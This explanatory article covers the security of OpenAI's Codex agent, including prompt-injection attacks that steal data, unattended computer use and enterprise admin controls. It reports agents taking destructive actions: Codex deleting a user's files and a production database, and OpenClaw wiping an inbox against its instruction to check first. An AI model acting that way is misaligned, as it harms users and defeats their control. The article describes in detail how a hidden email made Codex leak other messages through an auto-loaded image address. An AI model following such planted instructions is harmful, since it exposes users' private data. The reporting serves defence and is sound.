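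Tech Brew reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had mused about going further, with a "descendant of ChatGPT" that could watch a user's computer all the time and have "perfect context of your whole life".

Users who only want to show ChatGPT an error message don't need a continuous record. They can press both Command keys to take what OpenAI calls an Appshot, which attaches a screenshot of the front window to the chat, along with any text the application makes available. An Appshot can still include someone else's message, but the user chooses which window to capture and when.

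## Can a hostile email or web page make Codex leak connected data?

A hostile email could make the version of Codex that OpenAI released in April 2026 leak connected data. Five days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor told OpenAI that one message could make Codex leak other emails from the same inbox. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, and its newer models resist such attacks much better. But its approval rules for connected apps mainly guard against unwanted changes, and this attack didn't need to change anything.

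### What the approval rules cover

According to OpenAI's manual page *Plugins* (May 2026 copy), the user's existing approval settings still apply after they install a plugin. Each outside service's own rules on sign-in, privacy and data sharing also apply. For example, if Codex posts a summary in Slack, Slack's terms govern what happens to it there.

Uninstalling a plugin removes it from Codex but leaves its connected apps in place until the user manages them in ChatGPT. Someone who tries the Gmail plugin for an afternoon and then uninstalls it may still have Gmail connected months later.

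Codex works with a connected app through tools, each of which does one job, such as searching messages or deleting one. The tool's maker can label it as read-only, destructive, or reaching outside systems. Codex must always ask the user before calling a tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. This rule predates the April update. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) added it to Codex's code on 20 February, and OpenAI had put it in the manual by March.

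For tools without the destructive label, OpenAI says only that Codex "can" ask for approval when the tool advertises side effects. In a mailbox, Codex should therefore ask before deleting a message and may ask before sending one. It can usually search and read messages without asking, because neither changes anything.

Later versions made that division more explicit. Until July, users could have Codex ask about every tool call or only about those whose labels suggested a risk. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a third choice, added on 7 July, which lets tools labeled read-only run without approval and requires it for the rest. By November, OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* listed "Always ask", "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" among the options, with the last applying unless another setting overrides it. These options change when the user must approve an action,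 but not which data the app can reach.

### What a label can't tell Codex

Codex relies on the maker of each tool to label it honestly. Under the Model Context Protocol, the standard behind many of these tools, the labels are hints that software should distrust unless they come from a trusted server. Vaughan (2026) points out in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* that a malicious server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. OpenAI's rule about conflicting labels wouldn't help, because the destructive label would be missing.

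This is mostly a danger with tools from unfamiliar sources. OpenAI selects some of the plugins in its directory, but users can also install ones they or their colleagues made.

A larger problem is that even an accurate read-only label doesn't guarantee that a tool is safe to use. A tool that searches email is read-only whatever the emails contain, so its label doesn't help Codex distinguish a newsletter or contract from an attacker's message. Read-only tools can also send data out. When Codex searches an outside service, that service receives the search terms, and a dishonest operator could collect them.

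### Training and sharing

OpenAI applies the same training defaults to connected-app data as to the rest of a user's content. According to its November help page, the company may train on this data from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but by default doesn't train on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts.

Information also moves between services for purposes other than training. ChatGPT can save details from a connected app in its memory, unless the app restricts this, and can use them in web searches. An app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, details from memory, and the user's IP address and approximate location. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) adds that apps get only what is in each request, rather than a continuing feed of the user's memories.

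OpenAI also keeps the credentials for connected accounts out of the text it gives the model, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing the token that opens a Gmail account. This doesn't protect the emails themselves, because the model has to read them to do its work.

### Why an agent that reads email is exposed

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can access private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send information out. The theft fails if any of these is missing. For example, an agent that reads only the user's own notes never receives the attacker's instructions.

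An inbox contains both private data, such as letters from the user's bank or lawyer, and untrusted text, because anyone who knows the address can send a message to it. OpenAI trains its models to give a stranger's email less authority than the user's request, but that training can fail.

OpenAI was familiar with the problem. Researchers at the company Zenity had earlier hidden instructions in a Google Doc using white text at font size 1, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The document made ChatGPT retrieve data from the victim's Google Drive, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. The attacker only had to share the document with the victim.

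Web pages can also carry malicious instructions. Searching OpenAI's stored copy of the web reduces Codex's exposure to pages an attacker has just written, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. When Codex has full access, it searches the live web by default, and a page it opens in a signed-in browser could contain instructions to go to the user's other accounts.

By November, the attacker might not have to wait for the user to ask about their email, because eligible users can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An attacker who knows or guesses that someone has such a task can start it by sending them a message, though the task pauses if an action needs approval.

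In the June whitepaper, OpenAI describes its defense in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where an attacker's text can enter, such as an email. A sink is an action that could do harm if the model follows that text, such as opening a link. If the software blocks the sink, the user's data is safe even when the model follows the attacker's text. The safeguards OpenAI lists block links to untrusted destinations, request approval before consequential actions, and monitor for unusual activity.

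These protections are sensible, but the whitepaper is mainly about apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns organizations there to treat its controls for ChatGPT apps and for Codex as separate. OpenAI left at least one sink open in the April version of Codex.

### The email that leaked the others

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the attack. A user made an ordinary request, asking Codex to triage their email. OpenAI had demonstrated this task at the launch, and its email plugin included a skill for it. One email, sent by an outsider, contained hidden instructions. Codex read it along with the rest, without showing the contents to the user.

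The message led the model to include an image from the internet in its reply. An app displays such an image by requesting it from a web address, and Codex had put the text of the other emails into that address. The desktop app made the request automatically, which sent the text to an online form the attacker controlled. The user had done nothing since asking Codex to triage the inbox.

The leaked messages included legal correspondence, security notifications and an organization's financial planning. PromptArmor used an email for the demonstration but said the same method could work from any untrusted source that Codex read.

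PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April through HackerOne, a service that handles security reports for companies. HackerOne asked for more details on 6 May, and PromptArmor replied the same day. HackerOne validated and triaged the report on 14 May. When PromptArmor published its account on 21 May, it wrote that OpenAI had fixed the flaw but did not give a date for the fix.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors companies' AI products for this kind of risk, so it benefits from alarming findings. It demonstrated the attack but doesn't report how often it worked or claim that anyone used it on a real victim. But HackerOne validated the flaw and OpenAI fixed it, which makes the basic finding credible.

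### Which safeguards never triggered?

Codex had several controls that might seem to prevent this. The explanations below are inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of them, because PromptArmor reports only that the attack needed no user approval.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the leak |
|---|---|
| Approval for destructive tools | Codex only had to read the emails |
| Network block in the sandbox | The block covers commands, but the app itself requested the image |
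| App approval | Codex used the email plugin and didn't have to operate a mail application |
| Website approval | OpenAI applies it to the browser tools, and the image loaded in Codex's reply |
| The model's own confirmations | The model had to recognize that writing a reply could send data out |
| Auto-review by a second model | It checks only actions that already need approval |

According to OpenAI's manual, Auto-review doesn't run when a tool call stays within the allowed policy. Each step in PromptArmor's attack seems to have stayed within it. Codex read emails at the user's request and wrote a reply, as it does in every conversation. The harm came from how the app displayed the reply.

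A stricter approval setting would probably not have helped much. A user who had chosen to approve every read would have seen a request to read their email just after asking Codex to read it, so they would have had no reason to refuse.

The remaining defense was the model's training to resist instructions in untrusted text, and it failed in the demonstration. A strict control on links might have stopped the request, but a filter that allowed all Google sites would have let the emails through because the attacker used a Google Form.

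### A similar flaw in the Mac app

On 6 July 2026, OpenAI published MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It describes a flaw in the Codex desktop app for macOS that also involved images in the model's replies. An attacker could hide private data in an image address by planting instructions in something Codex read that got the model to write the address. When the app loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server without a further click. OpenAI warned that the flaw could expose access keys, source code and data from connected tools.

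This closely resembles PromptArmor's attack, but the two may be separate discoveries. The entry credits the original report to someone using the name wuzzi23 and an independent report to Itay Ravia of Cato Networks, and it doesn't mention PromptArmor. Either way, at least two people outside OpenAI found that Codex could leak data by loading images.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 26.527.31326 by stopping the app from loading remote images in replies. This is a good fix because it doesn't depend on the model spotting an attack. Even if the model writes the same image address again, the app will not request it.

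Version 26.527 for Windows came out on 29 May. If the fixed Mac version came out at about the same time, it arrived roughly a week after PromptArmor published its account. If the reports concerned the same flaw, attackers could have copied the method during that week.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity. It judged that the attack was easy to carry out and could expose a lot of confidential data, but couldn't alter data or disrupt the system. The score is also lower because the user has to take part, presumably by giving Codex a task that includes the hostile text. Without that requirement, the score would be 7.5, or high severity. The requirement does little to protect someone who sorts their email with Codex every morning.

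OpenAI knew of no real attacks when it published the entry. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), a page from a vulnerability-tracking service, still listed no evidence of any on 19 November. That is reassuring, but a victim would have had little to notice, because the user asked for a summary of their inbox and the app loaded an image.

Anyone still using an older version should update. If they can't, OpenAI advises avoiding untrusted content and data from connected tools, which effectively rules out using Codex for email.

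### What the scores measured in April

OpenAI tests whether its models resist instructions hidden in data from connected apps, which it calls connectors in these tests. A score of 1.000 means the model resisted every attack. OpenAI reported 0.998 for GPT-5.4 in March and 0.963 for GPT-5.5 a week after the Codex launch.

These figures don't rule out a successful attack like PromptArmor's. OpenAI cautioned in the March card that it had split its data between training and testing, so the test didn't show whether the model could resist attacks unlike those it had trained on. PromptArmor wasn't limited to that data and could write any message it liked.

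Because these are tests of the model alone, the scores also give no indication that the Codex app would load a stranger's image automatically.

GPT-5.5's lower score is harder to interpret. Its failure rate was 3.7%, about 18 times GPT-5.4's 0.2%, but in July OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on the connector test. OpenAI says that it compares recent versions of its models and that scores can vary slightly, so it may have improved GPT-5.5 after launch. It doesn't explain this change.

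### Harder attacks

In July, OpenAI also published results from stronger attacks on search and on function calls, which are the requests a model makes to use a tool. GPT-5.4, which MacStories had used in Codex at the launch, scored 0.697, compared with 0.978 in March on an easier test of function calls. The July test also covers search, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model is much more vulnerable to a determined attacker than its March score made it seem.

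By then, OpenAI had built a better attacker of its own. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to write prompt injections. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made another model fail, and the other models earned rewards for resisting it and finishing their original tasks. As the defending models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

In a test against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It could defeat nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested it in ten data-theft scenarios against a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini, and it succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to attack. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but it does not include GPT-Red in its products.

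The results for GPT-5.6 came out in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content such as an email or web page, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the smaller models in the family. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to make the model break its higher-ranking rules, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

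For someone with a connected inbox, the indirect figure matters more. TechRepublic cautions that the figures are success rates in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach. An attacker outside OpenAI doesn't have GPT-Red, and most emails contain no attack.

In September, OpenAI retired the old connector test because recent models had reached the top of its scale. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. The table shows each score as the share of attacks the model resisted.

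| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors, at each model's release | 0.998 | 0.963 | 1.000 | Retired |
| Stronger attacks on search and function calls | 0.697 | Not reported | 0.910 | Retired |
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Not reported | Not reported | 0.962 | 0.998 |

Sol resisted every known connector attack but still failed 3.77% of the time against GPT-Red, which is a good reason to distrust perfect scores on a fixed set of attacks. The same caution applies to Astra's result, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra and then tested it with GPT-Red.

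The outside test is therefore more informative. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a contest in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents powered by 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tools and computer use. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is much higher than the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's own test might suggest. The two figures differ partly because the 8.5% estimate allows for repeated attempts, which a real attacker would make.

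In a test closer to a hostile web page, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where other posts encouraged them to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so Sol's figure is a poor guide to ordinary browsing, but the difference between the models is large.

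### Low rates and many inboxes

An attacker can test different wordings of a prompt injection on their own copy of the product, then send the one that works to thousands of people. An average failure rate can obscure this by making prompt injection look like a software error that occurs at random.

Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people who all let the agent read their inboxes, and each message is as effective as GPT-Red's attacks were in OpenAI's tests. If nothing else stopped the attacks and each inbox were an independent trial, about 377 would succeed with Sol and about 21 with Astra. The total could be far higher if one wording reliably fooled the model.

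Willison (2026) takes a similar view. In June, he discussed an email agent that had withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets, and agreed that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against using such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because thousands of failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail. Leaking an email is irreversible in this sense, because the information can't be taken back from the attacker.

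TechRepublic reasonably recommends requiring human approval for data exports, payments and destructive actions. But in PromptArmor's demonstration, Codex didn't treat the image as an export, so it didn't ask for approval. OpenAI closed that route in the Mac app by blocking the images. Users can also limit what an attack could reach by disconnecting accounts they no longer need. They have to do this in ChatGPT's settings, because uninstalling the plugin isn't enough.

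## What protects the computer when nobody is watching?

Most of Codex's safeguards work by asking the user for permission, for example to use Mail or run a command outside the sandbox. If the user is away, Codex has to wait for an answer, give up on the step, or rely on permission the user gave earlier.

The table compares a user who is busy at the same Mac, one who has left a scheduled task to run, and one who has locked the Mac and gone out. It is based on OpenAI's manual as of late May 2026, and some entries are inferred.

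| | Busy at the same Mac | Scheduled run, user away | Locked Mac, task sent from a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a request? | The user, if they notice it | Usually nobody, because Codex doesn't ask | The user, on the phone |
| Who can stop the work? | The user, at once | The user, after returning or from a connected phone | The user, from the phone; anyone who touches the keyboard or mouse interrupts the clicking |
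| Which earlier consents apply? | System permissions, "Always allow" choices, command rules and connected accounts | Default sandbox mode, command rules and connected accounts; "Always allow" is unclear | The same as at the unlocked Mac, plus the user's choice to enable locked use |

### Busy at the same Mac

OpenAI tells users they can stop a task or take over the computer at any time, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. Someone writing a report while Codex fills in forms in another window may see a wrong entry only after Codex has submitted it. Stopping the task then prevents further mistakes, but it doesn't retract the submitted form.

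Since mid-May, users have also been able to follow Codex's work from their phones. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026) describes how they connect to Codex on the Mac by scanning a QR code. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the phone can notify them when Codex finishes or needs attention, and they can use it to approve actions, change their instructions and view screenshots. The Mac's sandbox and approval settings still apply.

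Supervising Codex from a phone depends on the connection. If the phone loses its signal, Codex could presumably keep working on the Mac without the user being able to see or stop it. OpenAI lists "steer active work" among the remote functions but doesn't mention a stop button. A user could send a message telling Codex to stop, but this would work only if the model follows the instruction.

### Work that starts on its own

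In April, OpenAI expanded automations, Codex's scheduled tasks, to let them return to an existing thread and use what Codex had learned there. Codex could also resume such a thread on its own, even weeks later. OpenAI said teams used automations to finish open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) and to keep up with conversations in Slack, Gmail and Notion.

According to a 26 May copy of OpenAI's *Automations*, these runs use the user's default sandbox settings and, unless an organization forbids it, the "never" approval policy, so any step that needs more access than the sandbox allows fails. In workspace-write mode, the steps that fail are changing files outside the workspace, using the network and "working with apps on your computer". The user can write rules that exempt particular commands.

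Taken literally, this means that a scheduled run can't operate Mac applications unless the user has given Codex full access. That would be a substantial safeguard because it separates two of the main abilities OpenAI launched in April. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the restriction covers the computer use plugin or only commands that control applications. It also doesn't say whether "Always allow" creates an exception.

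Suppose a user schedules Codex to download a sales export every Friday night, clean it up and write a summary. In workspace-write mode, Codex can edit files in the project folder, but its download command fails. On Monday, the user finds no summary, or one based on last week's figures.

To make the download work, OpenAI recommends keeping workspace-write and adding a rule for the necessary command. Switching to full access would also allow the download, but Codex could then change the user's other files and run any command without asking. OpenAI warns that this carries "elevated risk".

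In Git projects, the user can also run the automation in a worktree, a separate working copy, so that it doesn't alter unfinished work. In folders without version control, Codex works directly on the original files.

Codex sends a run's findings to an inbox called Triage and automatically archives runs with no findings. This keeps the inbox short, but if the model fails to detect its own mistake, the user may not see the run that contains it.

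OpenAI advises users to try the prompt in an ordinary thread before scheduling it, and to review the first few results. This is sensible, but a successful trial can be misleading. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue tested OpenClaw, a different agent, on a practice inbox for weeks. When she moved it to her real inbox, it lost her original instruction and deleted everything, although she had told it to check with her before acting. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

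An automation can also change how Codex behaves later. In one of OpenAI's examples, Codex reads the previous day's sessions and updates the user's skills if it finds problems. If Codex misunderstood a session, or an attacker had planted instructions in it, bad advice could end up in a skill that Codex uses for months. In the sample prompt, OpenAI asks Codex to report any skills it makes but doesn't ask it to wait for approval.

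### What does "stay present" mean?

In its manual, OpenAI recommends computer use for "a scoped task in the background while you keep working elsewhere", but advises users to stay present for payments, passwords and other sensitive settings. Users can follow both pieces of advice by dividing their work by risk. For example, Codex could compare invoices with orders overnight and leave the user to make the payments in the morning.

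Some tasks don't stay in one category, though. A user might ask Codex to find out why a subscription lapsed, and Codex might find that the saved card has expired. The next useful step is on a payment page, but the user assigned what sounded like a simple lookup and is now away. If Codex already has access to the browser, the model has to recognize that it should stop there.

Users therefore have to set limits in advance. OpenAI says the prompt for an automation that returns to the same thread should specify when Codex should stop or ask for input. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, an August guide for the combined ChatGPT app, includes a sample prompt for daily meeting briefs "without sending messages or changing events". This is a good instruction, but it depends on the model following it. Requiring approval for every action except reading in the Gmail and Calendar connections would be a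 firmer limit.

It is unclear whether someone approving steps from a phone counts as "present". They can answer each request, but may see only a description and a screenshot of what Codex is doing. That may be enough to approve a software test, but to approve a payment they would at least need to see the recipient and the amount.

### How locked use works

Before locked use arrived in May, a user who wanted Codex to operate applications remotely had to leave the Mac unlocked, which heise called insecure. Anyone passing the desk could read the screen or use the computer.

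Locked use is off until the user enables it in Codex's settings. Codex then installs an authorization plug-in, a component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking the Mac. Suppose a user locks her Mac at the office and, from the train, asks Codex to reproduce a bug in a desktop app. OpenAI's description implies the following steps:

1. Codex reaches a point where it needs the desktop app.
2. It checks that the unlock attempt belongs to an active, trusted "turn" of computer use, meaning a stretch of work on her task.
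3. It temporarily unlocks the Mac, covers every display and blocks anyone at the desk from using it.
4. If it detects input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It can't unlock it automatically after that until she has unlocked it by hand.

An OpenAI image described by MacRumors shows a locked screen with the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock. A colleague can therefore see that the computer is in use, but not what Codex is doing.

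OpenAI says that other applications and local processes can't use this route to unlock the Mac. The authorization is "short-lived" and applies only to the current unlock attempt. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how long it lasts, what makes a turn "trusted", or how long the desktop can stay unlocked behind the covers during a long task.

It is also unclear whether locked use works for scheduled tasks. OpenAI's instructions describe only a task that the user starts from a connected device after the screen has locked.

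### A passer-by and a wrong click

Locked use protects well against a passer-by, who can neither read the screen nor take over the session. If someone bumps the mouse, the Mac locks and Codex can't continue in the app until the user returns, which is inconvenient but safe.

The lock doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes. If the user has approved Mail, Codex can still email a client's file to the wrong person. A hostile web page can mislead the model as easily as it could on an unlocked Mac. The covered displays may also make mistakes harder to catch, because colleagues can't see the screen.

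Touching the mouse may not stop the whole task. OpenAI says that Codex relocks the Mac when this happens, but doesn't say that it cancels the thread. Commands can run while the screen is locked, so Codex might keep running them.

The security of the user's phone also matters more, because someone who got hold of it unlocked could presumably send tasks to the Mac without knowing the Mac's password. Users can manage connected devices in Codex's settings on the Mac, and anyone who loses a phone should check them there.

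The top-rated reader comments under MacRumors' report were hostile. Some commenters feared that Codex might lock them out of their own computers, though OpenAI says the user can still unlock the Mac by hand. Another, SilmarilFinder, mocked the idea of giving "a sketchy AI company" control of a laptop even when it was locked. Covering the displays doesn't address that objection, which was to trusting OpenAI and its agent at all.

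heise was more measured, but advised users to think carefully about what they were doing.

### What has gone wrong

There appears to be no published case of Codex causing serious harm by clicking in an application while its user was away, although testers have seen it miss buttons. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a user who was away may never trace a changed setting or a missing calendar entry back to Codex.

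The best-documented losses came from commands. According to Slashdot, one user reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all of his Mac's files, and days later the software engineer Bruno Lemos said the model had deleted his entire production database. A production database holds the live data of a working service.

Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, said the deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model tried to change HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's personal folder, so that it could use a temporary folder instead, but then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

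The sandbox in workspace-write mode should have blocked that deletion, unless the personal folder was itself the workspace. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't obviously account for the lost database, though, because production databases are usually on a server. He also said "most commonly", so TechFinitive goes slightly too far in reporting that the bug affected only systems with full access.

The accounts don't establish whether the users were at their computers when this happened. Even someone watching might not have had time to stop a single delete command. Unattended use is more dangerous when an agent makes a series of mistakes, as Yue's did, because someone at the computer could stop it after the first few.

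Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) says OpenAI had patched the flaw by 20 August. Renascence is a consultancy, so its report is weaker evidence than a release note from OpenAI would be.

TechFinitive reviewer Barry Collins concluded that he wouldn't give Codex both full access and permission to use every app, even on a separate machine with no personal data. OpenAI recommends a dedicated, always-on Mac for longer work, though not with full access. A separate Mac protects the files on the user's main computer, but Codex may still need to sign in to the same email account or company database from there.

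Collins would let Codex use any app for one job, with default permissions, and then turn that option off. He found the constant permission requests irritating and thought they removed much of the convenience. His approach would be even less practical for people who want to leave Codex unattended overnight, since somebody has to answer the requests.

Users can also run into faults when no task is active. A forum post from August, *Codex desktop app on macOS continuously creates zombie SkyComputerUseService processes*, reports that the app kept starting a computer use helper that exited but stayed in the Mac's list of processes. The user counted 30 of these processes within 55 seconds. The post doesn't describe unwanted clicking, but it shows that parts of computer use can run when the user hasn't asked for anything.

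### Unattended use by late 2026

In June, OpenAI updated scheduled tasks in ChatGPT so they could check the web and connected apps for changes. 9to5Mac reported that tasks could run no more than once an hour and that unattended ones might pause automatically after a period of inactivity. That pause could stop a job the user has forgotten about.

In August, OpenAI opened the upgraded scheduling tool to free accounts. Bonifacic (2026), in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*, also reported that paying users could set tasks to start automatically when something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI limits active tasks, from three on free accounts to 15 on Pro and Enterprise, according to its *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

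The combined app gives users a clearer view of what they have left running. The Scheduled tab shows each task's next run, latest result and history, and lets users edit its instructions, pause it or delete it. Tasks that need only connected services can run in the cloud, but those that need local files require the computer to be on and the app open. A cloud run doesn't touch files on the Mac, but it can still affect the user's email and other connected accounts.

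The News International's *ChatGPT Work can log into websites to complete tasks for you* (2026) reported in late August that ChatGPT Work, the part of the app for delegated tasks, could now sign in to password-protected sites and finish a job there. Previously, it had stalled at the login page and handed control back to the user. This was inconvenient, but it brought a person back to the task just before the agent entered a private account.

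The status of locked use is less certain. OpenAI doesn't mention it in its August guide to computer use, or say that it has withdrawn the feature. Computer use reached Europe in June, but it is unclear whether locked use did too.

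## Who could switch these features on, and what could an employer forbid?

At launch, Mac users outside Europe could install computer use with an ordinary ChatGPT account. An employer could block it for staff with one setting, but OpenAI's documents from that spring describe no company-wide way to allow it in some applications and forbid it in others. OpenAI added such a control later in the year.

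### Availability by region and account

OpenAI said in its launch post that computer use would reach the EU and the UK "soon". The *Codex changelog* (2026) lists the excluded places as the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland.

| Feature | At release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Mac only, outside the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Windows in May; Enterprise accounts outside Europe in June; Europe from 16 June |
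| Memory and suggestions based on the user's work | Not for Enterprise, Edu, EU or UK users | Memory in Europe from 16 June; the changelog gives no separate date for Enterprise and Edu |
| Chronicle | Pro subscribers on the Mac, from 20 April | Pro subscribers in Europe from 16 June |

Enterprise customers got computer use later than the launch post implied. In April, OpenAI mentioned only regional limits, but the changelog lists computer use for Enterprise users outside Europe as a new feature of version 26.609, released in June.

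OpenAI (2026) announced on X on 16 June that the features were rolling out in Europe that week. *Codex CLI in Europe* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the same date for the release. Chronicle was opt-in, and Memories was off by default. OpenAI didn't say whether the release included European Enterprise accounts.

European users may simply have received the usual default for Memories, although Windows Report took it as a sign of stricter privacy rules in the region. OpenAI's manual had described Memories as off by default in May, without limiting this to Europe.

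### Why did Europe wait?

OpenAI's launch post, changelog and June announcement do not include a reason for the delay. OpenAI had also disabled browser and computer use in some regions without a public explanation, according to a longform.social report on an app update around the start of May.

The Next Web inferred a conflict with European data protection law. Several principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could cause difficulty. Data minimization means collecting only the personal data a purpose requires, but a screenshot of an inbox shows many messages unrelated to the task. Purpose limitation restricts reusing data for unrelated purposes, and memory carries details from one task into another. A company also needs a legal basis for processing personal data, including data about people who appear in a user's messages but have never dealt with OpenAI.

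The list of excluded countries fits this explanation fairly well. The UK and Switzerland are outside the EU but have similar data protection laws, so a law that applied only in the EU would not explain their exclusion. However, companies often group both countries with the EU for convenience.

The timing is harder to explain as a legal conflict. The GDPR's principles were the same in June as in April, yet OpenAI released the features. European law also doesn't explain why Enterprise customers elsewhere had to wait until June for computer use. OpenAI may have needed time for a legal review, or it may have staged the release for several reasons. In June, it again excluded the same region from the launch of Record & Replay, which turns a task demonstrated on the Mac into a skill.

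### Defaults and requirements

A company can first decide whether staff can use Codex on their own machines at all. OpenAI's *Admin Setup*, in a copy from 11 May, describes a workspace switch for "Codex Local", which covers the desktop app, the command-line version and the extension for code editors. With the switch off, anyone who tries to use them gets an error message with an instruction to contact their administrator. Companies can also grant access by role, for example to engineers but not to the finance department.

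OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in a copy from 26 May, describes two kinds of settings that give administrators finer control. Managed defaults are starting values. If a company sets a default model, an employee can choose another during a session, but Codex returns to the company's choice the next time it starts. Requirements are limits that employees can't override. If an employee's settings conflict with one, Codex uses a permitted value and notifies the employee. For compatibility with older versions, Codex also treats a sandbox mode or approval policy in the defaults file as a requirement.

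Administrators write requirements in a text file called requirements.toml. This short example uses settings that OpenAI documents:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[features]
computer_use = false
memories = false

[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh"]
```

| Line | Effect |
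|---|---|
| `allowed_sandbox_modes` | Employees can choose either sandboxed mode, but not full access |
| `allowed_approval_policies` | Employees can't choose "never", the policy under which Codex doesn't ask |
| `allowed_web_search_modes` | Codex can search OpenAI's stored copy of the web, but not the live web |
| `[features]` | The lines below this heading turn features on or off |
| `computer_use` | Employees can't use computer use or install it |
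| `memories` | Employees can't turn on Memories |
| `[permissions.filesystem]` | The line below this heading restricts access to files |
| `deny_read` | Codex can't read a folder that usually holds keys for logging in to other computers |

Codex allows any feature the file leaves out. The example doesn't mention `browser_use`, so Codex could still work on websites through its own browser tools. A company that wants to stop Codex from clicking anywhere has to turn off both computer use and browser use.

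Administrators can also forbid particular commands, list the MCP servers employees may connect to, and set the internet domains that commands may reach. They can't use requirements to approve a command in advance, because OpenAI accepts only "prompt" and "forbidden" in these command rules.

### When a requirement doesn't apply

A company can deliver requirements from OpenAI's servers, through the software it uses to manage employees' Macs, or in a file on each computer. Changes made through OpenAI's servers take effect without anyone touching the machines, but OpenAI applies these cloud requirements only on a "best-effort" basis. If Codex finds no valid saved copy, it tries to download the requirements, and if the download fails, it runs without them.

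A new laptop with a poor connection could start Codex with computer use available despite a company's ban. The company can reduce this risk by also putting its most important rules on the computer itself, since Codex combines requirements from all three places.

Cloud requirements also depend on the employee signing in with the company's ChatGPT account. Someone who signs in with a personal account would presumably not receive them.

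Overlapping groups can also cause mistakes. An employee with several roles gets the broadest access any of them allows, according to an OpenAI rollout guide from early March. With cloud requirements, however, Codex applies only the first group rule that matches. If the first rule limits one group to read-only mode and the second bans computer use for another, Codex ignores the ban for an employee who belongs to both.

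### What existed in April

Employers already had most of these controls at launch. OpenAI's March guide distinguishes requirements from managed defaults, and a note in *codex-core* dates the enforceable feature switches to 4 March, six weeks before the release. *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), published on 27 April, covers the switch for computer use along with rules for commands, files and MCP servers.

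Vaughan puts the switch under the heading `feature_requirements`, while OpenAI's May page uses `features`. An administrator working from an old example should check that computer use has disappeared from an employee's app.

In June, OpenAI added controls for individual applications on Windows. By November, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* described them for both Windows and macOS. A company can block every application by default and then allow only a few, such as a spreadsheet program and the app its developers are testing. If two rules conflict, Codex follows the one that blocks. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program checks the program's verified publisher, so renaming a blocked program doesn't get around the rule.

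Administrators can also stop employees from saving "Always allow" choices. Even if company policy allows an application, the employee still has to approve it when Codex asks. For websites, administrators can control uploads and downloads separately and make an ordinary approval last for one turn or one thread.

Companies can prevent employees from turning on locked use on a Mac, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't stop locked use on Macs where it is already on. A company that adopts the rule late has to find those Macs and turn the feature off.

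### Plugins and connected apps

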